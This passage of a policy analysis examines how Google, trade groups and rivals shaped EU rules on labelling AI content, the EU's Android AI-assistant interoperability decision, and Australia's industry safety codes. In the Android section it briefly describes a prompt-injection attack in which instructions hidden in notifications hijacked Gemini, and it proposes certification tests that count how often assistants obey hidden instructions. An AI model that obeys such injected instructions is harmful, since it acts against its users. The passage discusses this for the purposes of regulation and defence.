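Most of the requirements that were removed disappeared between December and March. The experts explained that they had made measures voluntary where these went beyond the Act. That is a good explanation for the changes to model developers' duties, since Article 50 applies only to AI systems, the finished products that people use, not to the models inside them, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes. The March draft also brought commercial relief, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the draft as "reducing the compliance burden".

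Technical limits may explain other changes. Marks in the weights of an open model would have helped companies that build on it, but the December glossary already described the security of such marks as "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the key. In June the experts wrote that forensic detection was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

The experts treated open standards differently for metadata and watermarks. In June they required signatories to adopt established standards or best practices for metadata, so that anyone can read it. They left watermarks to each company, because no standard existed. Instead, signatories must connect their watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 in at least one of four ways:

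- a standard connection through which other software can send queries to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a joint detection service that other signatories can join
- another solution that works comparably well

This arrangement suits a company with its own watermark, which can keep the method secret as long as outsiders can use the detector. It also suits the members of C2PA, since the experts considered a standard ready only for metadata.

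The code also covers visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. In December the experts wanted publishers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but dropped the distinction in March. The final code comes with three free EU icons, which publishers may replace with an equivalent. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), user tests in several member states showed that icons with a word such as "modified" were noticeably clearer than those without.

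### What Google asked for

In their introductions, the experts thank participants but do not say who asked for which change. The best evidence comes from Google, whose response to the March draft is in the lobby register of the German parliament, although each page carries the heading "Attorney-client privilege". Google has an interest in the code because it must mark the output of its own AI systems, controls a watermark, and runs platforms where other companies' marked content appears. Its response lists 15 problems and makes a recommendation for each.

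| Subject | March draft | Google's request | June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | At least two | One | Two, except for plain text and some closed products |
| Publicly readable watermark | Required for audio, images and video | Delete | No longer required |
| Outside suppliers of marking tools | Must adhere to the code and prove compliance | Delete the condition | Condition removed |
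| Common detection interface for all companies | Help to develop one | Delete | Choose one of four ways to connect detectors |
| Free detection tool | Required | Delete or make voluntary | Required, but small providers may charge heavy users |
| Confidence in the detection result | Show where feasible | Drop | Not required |
| Signed, downloadable result | Required on request | Drop | Required on request |
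| Testing before release | Required | Delete or make optional | Required |

Google got its way on several narrow clauses but not on the main ones. The experts kept the most expensive parts of the code, which are testing, free detection and two layers of marking. Google also complained that "encouraged", "optional" and "recommended" had no clear legal meaning. The final text defines its terms and states that encouraged measures are not legally required.

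The condition on outside suppliers is one of the closest matches. Google named four measures that allowed signatories to rely on a supplier only if it adhered to the code, and argued that this condition distorted competition and might deter investment. The experts removed it from all four. The removal helps specialist vendors that don't want to sign, and would help Google if Google supplied its watermark to others. Signatories also get a wider choice of suppliers, although they remain responsible if the tool fails. But the experts may have had a legal reason for the change, because the Act puts no duty on such suppliers.

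The publicly readable watermark was the only large technical requirement that the experts added in March and withdrew in June. It was meant to direct people to the right detector after somebody had stripped the metadata. Google said the requirement "manifestly exceeds" Article 50. A company with a secret watermark has a commercial reason to resist a second, public one, which costs money and makes rival detectors easier to use. The company may also have a sound technical reason. The experts conceded in the March draft that the public mark offered no security guarantee, and they exempted it from the requirement to withstand attacks.

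Google also objected to a rule requiring companies to host detectors in the EU or let people run them locally. Freshfields writes that the rule was kept, but the final measures only require a cloud service to be accessible to users in the EU.

### Other participants with something at stake

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) is a trade association whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. All three generate content and belong to C2PA, so they must comply with the code and have an interest in which technique it favours. In its April 2026 comments, BSA mainly asks for narrower duties. It wants detection tools to be voluntary, and it wants the code not to apply to software code, business customers or internal company use. It does not promote metadata over watermarks.

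BSA based the last request on the definition of harm, arguing that Article 50 protects people from deception and that companies buying AI under contract know what they are buying. That argument is reasonable for an image that never leaves a factory, but weaker for an advertising agency, whose customer knows the image is artificial but whose audience does not. The experts granted no general exemption, but they let companies restrict a detector to the people who will see the content if safeguards keep it from the general public.

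Comparing some of BSA's requests with the final code can give a misleading impression of its influence. BSA asked the experts to add "where technically feasible" and "state-of-the-art" to the measure on robustness. Both qualifications are in the final code, but they were already in the March draft. BSA also objected to compulsory forensic detection, which the March draft had made optional, and its numbering of that measure matches the December version. BSA had probably carried these comments over from an earlier submission. They suggest what it asked for in January, before the experts relaxed the rules, but they can't have caused any change in June.

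BSA and three other technology associations also lobbied for the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 to be "simpler, less prescriptive". The experts left questions about the law's scope to these guidelines, so a company that lost an argument over the code could raise it again there.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, wanted companies to publish summaries of their compliance frameworks and test results. Where full disclosure was impossible, it wanted anyone to be able to request the documents without showing a specific interest. Signatories to the final code must give documentation to the authorities that enforce the Act if the authorities make a reasoned request, but the code does not require signatories to publish test results.

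### India's percentage for visible labels

An Indian government draft of October 2025 would reportedly have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of an image. The rule adopted in February 2026 reportedly dropped this minimum and shortened the deadlines for removing content.

The Indian percentage is easy to check without buying a detector, but it measures the size of the label, not whether anyone is deceived. A small label in the middle of a picture may work better than a large one along the bottom edge that the next person crops out. A label of the required size would also cover part of every harmless picture, while someone making a fraudulent one would ignore the rule. The Indian figure therefore has the same weakness as the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

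The change alone is weak evidence of influence. Companies that generate or host images benefited from smaller labels, but so did artists, advertisers and viewers who find large labels intrusive. Only a company's request to the ministry for the same change would link it to industry, and even then the practical objections might explain it better.

The shorter deadlines make the rule harder for platforms to follow, which weakens the case that industry simply got what it wanted. They may still affect companies differently. A large platform with its own detection software can act on a complaint quickly, while a small one may have to buy the software or remove content without checking it.

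### How much detection is enough

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives the purpose of the EU rules as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". The code adds fraud, impersonation and misinformation. The rules identify these harms broadly but do not specify how much harm is tolerable or how well a detector must work. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

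The final code calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure. It states that there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness. Its only technical threshold, 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), determines when plain text needs a watermark, not how reliably a detector must find it.

Vendors could describe the error rates of two detectors as low even if the detectors suit different uses. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 10,000 come from one company's generator. Detector A finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 9,500 correct warnings and 9,900 false ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. Detector B finds only 80% but wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, which gives 8,000 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A fact-checker who investigates every warning might accept A. A platform that labels pictures automatically would need B,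 because A would wrongly label thousands of photographers' pictures as AI-generated.

Even a perfect detector would find only the marks that cooperative companies add, not deception in general. A fraudster can remove the mark or use a system that does not add one. Slaughter and May point out that it is unclear who would be liable if somebody removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the deepfake on a platform.

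The lack of a threshold helps companies that already have a marking technique. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marking tools "according to internal benchmarks and industry best practices". Google has a watermark and presumably the tests it used to develop it, whereas a new company must create its own tests or rely on a supplier's. Signatories also choose which attacks to test against, although the attacks must be plausible.

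Some of this flexibility appeared after Google had asked for it. The March draft required companies to measure specific metrics, including the rate of false alarms and how often attacks succeeded. Google wanted the metrics to be examples only, and the June text refers to "relevant metrics", such as the error rate. Under the March draft, a company that wanted to use a single technique in future would have needed "independently verified benchmarks". In June, the experts asked for "recognised" benchmarks and, until these exist, accepted documented internal tests, subject to review by the authorities. But none of the three versions contained a numerical threshold, so comments on the drafts cannot have led to the removal of one.

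A numerical threshold would not necessarily have been better for smaller companies. If the experts had taken the figure from the best watermark on the market, its owner would have passed and competitors would have had to buy from it, the effect that Salop and Scheffman described. The vague standard lets a small company sign with a modest tool, including one from an open project, but it leaves the companies with the most data to decide in practice what a good result is.

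According to Freshfields, the duty to mark content began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market have until 2 December. Companies are therefore choosing their tools before there is an agreed way to compare them, and may be reluctant to switch later.

### Checking what vendors claim

Regulators have good reason to listen to vendors. A company that has watermarked millions of images knows which marks survive when an app recompresses a picture, information that an official drafting a rule lacks. Vendors also know what it takes to meet a requirement that looks simple on paper. For example, BSA noted that programmers routinely reformat and shorten generated software and translate it into other programming languages, which strips metadata and defeats watermarks. A regulator who ignored this might require a mark that disappears in ordinary use.

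The same companies benefit when officials believe them. Google told the experts that marks added by the underlying model were less robust than other marks and reduced the quality of the output. It may be right, but it gave no test results in that part of its response. Google and BSA also argued that public detectors help attackers, who can alter a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. The risk is real, and the code encourages companies to limit how often one user can send queries. But if only the vendor can run the detector, nobody else can find out how often it fails.

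A regulator could settle many of these disputes with a blind trial. It would give each vendor the same images to mark, mix them with unmarked photographs, and apply a fixed series of alterations. The final code already lists suitable alterations, such as compression, cropping, mirroring, screenshots, and printing and scanning. The vendors would then run their detectors without knowing which images were marked. The regulator would report the share of marks missed and the share of false alarms for each alteration, along with any loss of image quality.

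The trial does not need to be large. If a detector produces no false alarms on 3,000 unmarked images, the regulator can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, provided the sample resembles the images people check. Testing resistance to attack is harder because attackers adapt. The regulator could pay independent researchers to try to remove or forge the marks, and repeat the test as attack methods improve.

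The authorities have some of the powers they would need. Signatories must give them access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request, and the AI Office can endorse benchmarks after consulting the member states' AI Board and a taskforce in which signatories may take part. Companies in the taskforce will therefore help choose the tests for their own products. They should be able to suggest alterations that outsiders would overlook, but they should not control the test images or the pass mark. Publishing the results, as WITNESS wanted companies to do with their own, would let competitors and researchers challenge flattering results.

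## Competitors and market tests of companies' commitments

Experts drafted the EU's labelling code and asked companies to comment on it. In a market test, the company drafts its own commitments, and its rivals and customers comment on them. Rivals are useful critics because they know the product and have a strong incentive to look for loopholes, but they may also ask for changes that help only themselves.

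### From a stated concern to a binding decision

In the EU, a competition case that ends with commitments goes through six steps:

1. The European Commission investigates and sends the company a preliminary assessment. This contains its theory of harm, an account of how the company's conduct damages competition.
2. The company decides whether to offer commitments. The Commission cannot make it negotiate, and does not accept commitments where the conduct calls for a fine.
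3. The Commission publishes a summary of the case and the offer, and gives outsiders at least a month to comment.
4. The Commission tells the company what the comments were, and the company may improve its offer. A large change can lead to a second test.
5. If the offer meets its concerns, the Commission makes the commitments binding and closes the case without finding that the company broke the law.
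6. The Commission monitors compliance, and can fine the company or reopen the case if it breaks its promises.

Other authorities follow much the same steps. According to the OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), settlements or commitments featured in 40.7% of abuse-of-dominance cases in OECD countries between 2015 and 2020. Authorities like commitments because they avoid a full investigation and companies are less likely to challenge them in court. However, two studies from 2014 found that EU commitment decisions took 15% longer on average than infringement decisions.

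The theory of harm limits what rivals can properly ask for, because a commitment has to address the concern in the preliminary assessment and should not go much further. If the concern is that a company ranks its own shopping service above competing ones, a rival can properly object that the offer leaves the ranking unequal on phones, or that nobody could check compliance. It cannot properly ask for a share of the company's revenue, because that would not make the ranking fairer.

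The limit is less clear when the theory of harm is vague. Bougette and Marty (2025), in *The Proper Scope of Antitrust*, distinguish remedies that restore the competition a company damaged from remedies that redistribute business among companies, but find the two hard to separate in digital markets. A rival that wants a larger market share can therefore present its request as a way to restore competition.

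### Why the company's first offer matters

Authorities often let the company propose the first remedy. According to a 2025 OECD note on remedy design, this first proposal is unlikely to be disproportionate because a company will not propose anything more burdensome than necessary.

The same incentive can make the remedy ineffective. The OECD warns that companies can use their informational advantage to steer the discussion and design remedies "where they cannot lose", a phrase from the competition scholars Bostoen and van Wamel. For example, a company could offer to open a feature it privately plans to retire. Companies may also prolong the talks to keep profiting from the conduct in question.

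A market test is the main protection against such offers. The OECD notes that rivals can point out conduct that the offer does not cover but that would have the same effect, though their incentives may be biased too. One speaker at an OECD (2025) discussion saw companies' knowledge more favourably, saying that talks with online platforms during an inquiry had produced remedies that the authority might not have proposed, partly because platforms have engineering knowledge that officials lack.

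### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

One of the best-documented market tests of a protective measure comes from outside AI. From 2021 to 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) supervised Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. Google said the plan was meant to protect users' privacy, but it would also have hurt Google's competitors. The CMA published Google's offers and a summary of the comments on them, so outsiders can compare the two.

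A third-party cookie is a small file that a company other than the visited website stores in the browser. Advertising companies use these files to recognise the same person on different websites, choose advertisements and count sales. In January 2020 Google said it would phase them out within two years. It planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would do part of this work inside the browser and reveal less about each person.

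Rival advertising companies and publishers feared losing data that Google would still have from its own services, such as Search and YouTube. A group called Marketers for an Open Web complained to the CMA and wanted it to delay the change. The CMA opened a case in January 2021 over concerns that Google might restrict its rivals' tracking while keeping its own, favour its own advertising business, and deny Chrome users a real choice about their data. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox had already restricted third-party cookies, but neither company had an advertising business like Google's.

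Google first offered in June 2021 to develop the new tools under the CMA's supervision, avoid favouring its own business, and limit its use of personal data such as Chrome browsing histories for advertising. It would also wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, giving the CMA time to reopen the case. Google revised the offer in November, after the first consultation.

| Concern about the first offer | Change in the revised offer |
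|---|---|
| Google could cut off other useful information, such as IP addresses, before it removed cookies | Google delayed one such restriction and made promises about IP addresses |
| It was unclear which of its own data Google could still use | Google clarified its internal limits |
| Outsiders could not check compliance | A monitoring trustee approved by the CMA would check it |
| Google could ignore other companies' views | Google would report regularly on how it had taken them into account |
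| The commitments might end too early | They would last six years from acceptance |

The concern about IP addresses illustrates what the OECD expects from a market test. An IP address identifies a device's internet connection, and advertising companies can use it to recognise people without cookies. An offer covering only cookies would have let Google remove this substitute first. Rivals had a commercial reason to notice this, and the CMA might have taken longer to find it alone.

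The CMA consulted again on the revised offer and accepted the commitments in February 2022 with few further changes. The commitments required Google to take account of the effects on privacy, competition, publishers and advertisers, and users' experience, as well as technical feasibility. They set no figure for any of these factors and did not specify how to weigh one against another. They also did not ban the removal of cookies. A ban would have protected rivals most directly, but it would have blocked a change that could plausibly benefit privacy.

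Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome several times. In January 2024 it switched them off for 1% of users as a test, and in July 2024 it abandoned the plan and proposed asking users to choose instead. The UK's data protection regulator said it was disappointed. In April 2025 Google dropped the new prompt too. The CMA then consulted on ending the commitments, because Google no longer planned the conduct they covered, and released Google from them in October 2025.

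Rivals' comments improved Google's commitments, but the privacy protection never arrived. Google itself decided to abandon it, the replacement tools had technical problems, and Google's own advertising business earned money with the help of cookies, so the rivals can't be said to have defeated it. Still, years of supervision and testing gave opponents of the change more opportunities to object. A market test that judges a protective measure by its effect on competition can make the measure fairer without making it more likely to happen.

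### Rival assistants on Android

The EU's 2026 proceedings on Android dealt with AI directly. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. Google's Gemini could respond to a spoken wake word, see what was on the screen and operate other apps, but most of these features were closed to assistants that users installed themselves.

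The European Commission used a specification procedure, in which it tells a gatekeeper exactly how to comply. Unlike in a market test, the Commission writes the measures itself, but it asks rivals similar questions. It opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. In its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), it asked whether the measures would give rivals effective access, whether anything was missing, whether other companies could use the features in practice, and whether the deadlines were realistic.

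The DMA's duty limited what rivals could ask for, as a theory of harm does in a market test. A rival could ask for the access that Gemini had, but better access would have been outside the procedure. The Commission did not publish the comments, so users and researchers could not read them, and what individual rivals asked for is mostly unknown. It did give the comments to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had the most to lose from the measures and could reply to its rivals' evidence.

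Google objected that the draft would undermine privacy and security, and Apple agreed. *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple warned of "profound risks" and complained that the Commission was replacing the judgement of Google's engineers with its own after less than three months of work. Apple competes with Google in phones, but the DMA also requires it to open its own system, so its support did not independently confirm Google's objection. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) argues that both companies were invoking security to protect closed platforms.

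The risk they described was real, whatever their motives. An assistant that reads messages and operates apps can obey instructions hidden in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The security company SafeBreach hijacked Google's own Gemini assistant on Android by placing instructions in notifications, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026). The attack required no malicious app on the phone. Google had already taken measures against it in November 2025. The incident supports Google's claim that deep access is dangerous, but it also shows that keeping rivals out does not remove the danger.

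### What changed between April and July

The Commission adopted the final measures on 16 July 2026. The table compares them with the April draft.

| Subject | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features covered | 13 | 11, as two lost their separate entries |
| Who may use them | No restrictions by Google; only a neutral third party could verify apps, and only in the Play Store | No certification for six features; Google may require it for the other five |
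| Deadline for most features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Deadline for letting several assistants listen for wake words at once | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Progress reports with a public version | All | Final report on each feature; others if the Commission asks |
| Access to wake words and actions in apps | Often through specified technical interfaces | Google has more choice of method |

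Nearly all the changes favoured Google, but it lost on the main question and must still open all 11 features free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must also offer rivals any new functions of those features as soon as its own services get them. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* adds that Google cannot make access depend on the rival being the phone's default assistant.

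The five restricted features let an assistant read data stored by apps, make suggestions from the user's context, carry out tasks through apps, operate apps on the screen, and change system settings. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are almost exactly the features of greatest competitive value. They are also among the most dangerous, because the access to files and apps that makes an assistant valuable also makes it risky, so their competitive value does not show that Google chose them for commercial reasons.

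The Hacker News attributes the new safeguards to Google's complaints because none of the safeguards were in the April draft. The timing is consistent with this, and Google benefited from the change, but its published objections were mostly general warnings about security. In its submission, which is not public, Google may have asked for a certification scheme covering the five features.

*The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 briefing from the think tank EPICENTER, had similarly recommended open access at the level of ordinary apps and certification for deep access to the system. It proposed basing the certificate on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Commission adopted certification but left Google, the gatekeeper, to write the terms. The briefing or the security evidence may have persuaded officials that certification was necessary, but neither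 explains why they gave that task to Google.

The Commission's earlier decisions make this harder to explain. When it specified Apple's duties in March 2025, it ruled that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from access. It also noted that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to protect only the "integrity" of its system, using strictly necessary and proportionate measures. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably considered AI assistants riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case. That distinction would be reasonable, but the DMA does not define the boundary between integrity and security, so Google could present its security objections as integrity concerns.

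### A safety test written by a competitor

Google, which sells an AI assistant, will write the certification scheme, a safety rule for such assistants. Google may require evidence on four subjects: whether the assistant confirms the user's wishes before sensitive or irreversible actions, whether it limits accidental disclosure of data, whether it meets basic standards for mobile apps, and whether its developer has hardened it against attacks such as prompt injection. Google must involve the Commission before adding any other requirement.

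Several limits make it harder for Google to use the scheme against its rivals. Gemini must meet the same conditions. Independent certifiers can also approve assistants, free of charge, and Google must decide on applications within four weeks. Google may suspend an assistant only with consistent evidence of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm. Users can let an uncertified assistant in, one service at a time, and Google may not hide that option in the developer settings.

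Google still has considerable control because it approves the certifiers and writes the detailed tests. Under the measures, an assistant should be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but they set no numerical limit on the attacks it may fail to resist. If Google designed a demanding test around Gemini's defences, Gemini would need few changes to pass, while rivals would have to rebuild their defences to fit. Such a test would raise rivals' costs while looking like good security practice.

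A measurable test would leave less room for this. The certifiers could give every assistant, including Gemini, the same set of messages with hidden instructions and count how many of those instructions each one followed. They would have to change the messages regularly, because developers could otherwise train their assistants to recognise them. Rivals could help by supplying attacks that Google had not thought of, including some that work on Gemini.

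Google must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027. Rivals will be able to comment again, this time on a text written by Google, much as in a market test. Their comments may matter more than those on the April draft, because the detailed tests will determine how hard it is to get a certificate.

Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It says the measures "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to the Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that Google also requested interim relief, which could delay the measures until the court rules. Certification was at most a partial concession, since it did not satisfy Google.

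### How much detail rivals may have

On the same day, the Commission adopted a second decision that requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. The rivals' interest in detailed data conflicts with the privacy of Google's users, because the detail that helps a small search engine learn which results people choose also makes it easier to work out who searched for what.

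Under this method, Google first removes direct identifiers such as usernames and exact times. It then suppresses searches that contain rare terms, such as full names or street addresses. Finally, it makes the remaining details less precise until each user shares the same location, type of device and language with a minimum number of others. The April draft set that minimum at 50 people, and the July decision raised it to 1,000.

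For example, suppose 300 people in a town search in Finnish on the same type of device. Under the draft, Google could have shared their records with the town's name attached. Under the final rule, it would have to replace the town with a larger area containing at least 1,000 such people. That would make it harder to identify the one person in town who searched for a rare disease, but also harder for a new search engine to learn which local plumber people choose.

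The higher minimum benefited Google, because its rivals will get less precise data, and users, because their searches are better protected. The Commission also excluded recipients with fewer than 50,000 monthly users in the EU and companies controlled by countries that it considers a serious security risk. Google continued to call the anonymisation inadequate. The Commission has published the method, so outside experts can examine it, and may change it if independent evaluators find a problem. Only eligible companies that pass an audit will receive the data, and their contracts forbid them to try to identify people. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that officials developed the method with internal and external privacy experts, who had less to gain from the outcome than Google or its rivals.

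### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection law, handled a narrower problem without asking rivals for their views. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, suspecting that the company's chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false or invented. DeepSeek offered commitments to make the warnings clearer and easier to see. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had made the commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement.

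This was a consumer case, so the rules on market tests in competition cases did not apply. Italian consumer law does not require the authority to consult outsiders on commitments, and the authority did not announce a consultation. Consumer associations can apply to take part in such investigations, but this is not an open invitation to comment on an offer.

The authority might understandably not have wanted to hear from competitors. Their chatbots also give false answers, so they had an interest in the wording. Some might have argued for a warning like their own, so that they would not have to change it if the authority investigated them next. Others might have asked for a prominent warning on DeepSeek's chatbot alone. The authority would have learned little from either request about what users understand.

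The omission also mattered because people who study warnings could have told the authority whether this one was likely to work. A clear and prominent warning may not lead anybody to check an answer. One way to test this would be to show the old warning to half of a group of users and the new one to the other half, give them all the same answers with known errors, and count how many errors each half caught. If both halves caught the same number, DeepSeek would have improved its page without protecting its users. The authority defined the harm as inadequate information, and a company can remedy that without reducing the number of people who believe a false answer.

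### When rivals' comments help

Rivals' comments are most useful for judging whether an authority can check that a company keeps its commitments. A competitor that expects the company to cheat wants reports, outside monitors and precise definitions, and so do the people the rule protects. In the cookie case, rivals' concerns led to a trustee and clearer limits on data, without weakening privacy. The Android decision, by contrast, reduced public reporting. Wolters Kluwer argues that rivals can no longer follow Google's progress and report problems, so the Commission will have to find more of them itself.

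Comments on how much protection to require are less reliable. Advertising companies lose money when a browser reveals less about its users, and search engines learn less when Google removes details from its data. The gatekeeper has the opposite bias, because it can use the same protection to keep rivals out. Competitors' estimates of their lost business may be accurate, but an authority has to compare that loss with the benefit to users. It needs a separate estimate of the benefit, as the earlier example of exaggerated costs showed, and neither side is well placed to supply it.

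Rivals can also weaken a protective rule by asking for access that the authority cannot supervise. Access remedies have a poor record even when safety is not at issue. A 2005 Commission study of 96 merger remedies found that 57% had been effective, but only 40% of those that required a company to give others access, according to *Remedies in EU Merger Control*. The study relied mainly on interviews and covered decisions from 1996 to 2000, so it provides little evidence about AI assistants. Its findings still suggest that officials should examine whether they can enforce an access rule before they decide how much access to grant.

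Publishing the comments would help outsiders judge them. A company might hesitate to tell the authority that a safeguard is impossible if it already advertises that safeguard to customers, because somebody would notice the contradiction. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but the Commission already required contributors to the Android consultation to submit comments that Alphabet could read. They had therefore left out whatever they wanted to hide from their most powerful competitor, and the Commission could have published the same text with little further risk.

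## Australia's industry-drafted codes on abuse material and chatbots

In Australia, trade associations write the first draft of the online safety rules their members must obey. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can make the draft binding or reject it and write a rule instead. Julie Inman Grant was commissioner throughout two rounds of drafting. The first dealt with child sexual abuse material and other content that is mostly illegal, and the second with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. Both rounds came to cover generative AI.

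### How a draft becomes binding

The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores. Parliament intended industry bodies to write the codes, according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), and the Commissioner's office must first ask them to do so.

The Commissioner sends the associations a notice listing the matters a code must cover. The associations draft the code, consult the public and submit it to her. She can register it only if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If she refuses it, she may write an industry standard instead, after holding her own public consultation. Parliament can strike down a standard.

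A registered code binds every company in its section, including overseas companies that serve people in Australia. Companies therefore cannot bargain by refusing to sign, as they could with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Their advantage is instead that the industry associations receive the public's comments on the draft and decide what to accept, though the Commissioner sees a log of the comments and the associations' replies.

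### How film classification defines the harm

The Act bases its definition of harm on the National Classification Scheme, which Australia uses to rate films, computer games and publications. Class 1 material is anything that has been refused classification under the scheme or probably would be. Nobody may sell, hire, advertise or import it. The codes split it into class 1A, which includes child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and class 1B, which covers other crime and violence and drug-related material. Class 2 includes pornography and other content adults may see.

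Applying some of these categories requires judgement. For example, a violent scene with an artistic, medical or educational purpose may fall outside class 1B. The definition is most exact for "known" abuse material, meaning images and videos that specialist organisations have already viewed and verified. These organisations record a fingerprint, or hash, of each file, and online services check their users' files for matches without anyone viewing them.

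eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), which sets out the reasons for one of the later standards, puts the error rate of such tools at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service that checked 10 billion files a year would expect one false match every five years. For known material, then, the rule can name the injury, measure it and point to a precaution that works.

AI-generated abuse images fall within the same legal class as other abuse images, but hash matching finds only copies of images whose fingerprints are already on a list. It therefore misses newly generated ones. In 2023 eSafety acknowledged that, in many cases, nobody had yet effectively tested tools for finding new abuse material and deployed them at scale.

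### The first round and the two refusals

In April 2022 the Commissioner sent notices to six associations, including BSA, which later commented on the EU's labelling code. The associations submitted eight draft codes in November. In February 2023 she told them that none was likely to qualify. In *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes*, published by the charity ChildFund Australia, Ray (2023) complained that the drafts gave children less protection than they already had.

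One of the Commissioner's objections in *Statement of Preliminary Views* (Inman Grant, 2023) was that the draft for messaging services applied to "Australian end-users", whereas the Act protects "end-users in Australia". A company might have read the draft's phrase as excluding tourists or foreign students. The registered codes kept the industry's phrase but defined it to mean end-users in Australia.

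The associations submitted new versions in March 2023. On 31 May the Commissioner accepted five codes, refused two and reserved her decision on the code for search engines. One refused code covered apps, websites and file storage, which the Act calls designated internet services. The other covered relevant electronic services, such as email, messaging, online games and dating sites.

eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the first of these codes shows what the industry wanted to avoid. The draft required high-risk websites to look for known abuse material but did not extend this duty to services such as iCloud and Google Drive. eSafety had asked for this during the drafting, and the associations had declined because of "privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety answered that hash matching protected privacy and that some large storage services already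 used it.

Her other main objection was to an exemption for storage services. The draft required these services to have policies against illegal material, but excused them from enforcing those policies if they considered themselves unable to review what users reported. eSafety feared that companies would judge their ability by how they had already built their products and would never change the design. A precise definition of abuse material would not have closed this gap, because the exemption depended on each company's assessment of its own ability.

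The Commissioner called the missing requirements "non-negotiable". She also praised the associations for the "significant amendments" they had made since February, so the threat of refusal had changed the drafts before she carried it out.

### Search engines and generative AI

Google and Microsoft announced early in 2023 that they would build generative AI into their search engines, but the March draft of the search engine code did not deal with the risk this posed. The Commissioner did not reject the draft outright and gave the associations four weeks to revise it. They produced a new version in July and another in August, which she registered in September.

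The new code defined search results to include those that AI features produce. The other additions, listed in eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search code, require companies to take appropriate steps to keep abuse material out of AI-written answers, make clear when a user is interacting with AI, and improve their systems for reducing the risks of synthetic material.

AI-generated abuse images already counted as class 1 material when the associations wrote the March draft, but the draft had no measures for them. The associations added the measures after the Commissioner withheld registration. The legal definition did not change between March and August, which suggests that the regulator's power prompted the new measures, although the companies may also have wanted a code that fitted their new products. According to eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child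 sexual abuse*, the original version would have been out of date before it took effect.

### What companies won in the 2024 standards

The Commissioner then wrote standards for the two sections whose codes she had refused. She published drafts in November 2023, received 51 written submissions and held two roundtables, one for industry and one for civil society and academics. Her staff identified about 200 separate issues in the feedback. They also used parts of the refused codes as their starting point, so the associations still influenced the text.

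eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) and its companion, *Post consultation changes to the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024), give reasons for many of the changes. The table shows the main ones.

| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | Final standard, June 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses for not scanning for known material | Not technically feasible | Also if not reasonably practicable, or if scanning would create a systemic weakness or weaken end-to-end encryption | Companies face obstacles such as cost, and encrypted services needed an explicit mention |
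| Known pro-terror files in online storage | Detect and remove | Only if the company suspects them and several people have used the account | Hard to detect in stored files |
| Developers that supply AI models to businesses | Specific duties | Minimal duties | Market still developing; broader regulation under consideration |
| Platforms that distribute AI models | Safety staffing, investment and design reviews | Not required | Disproportionate and infeasible |
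| Reports by those platforms | Number of models that could foreseeably generate abuse or pro-terror material | Number found to break the platform's terms | Platforms could not identify such models in advance |
| Messaging services' compliance reports | Annual | On request | More targeted reporting |
| Product changes that make it much easier to generate high-impact material | No separate duty to notify | Company must notify eSafety | Companies should assess their risk correctly |

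Most of the changes helped regulated firms. The new rule on reports by model platforms is weaker than it looks, because a platform that seldom checks its models will find few that break its terms. The platform must still respond to users' complaints, which may reveal others.

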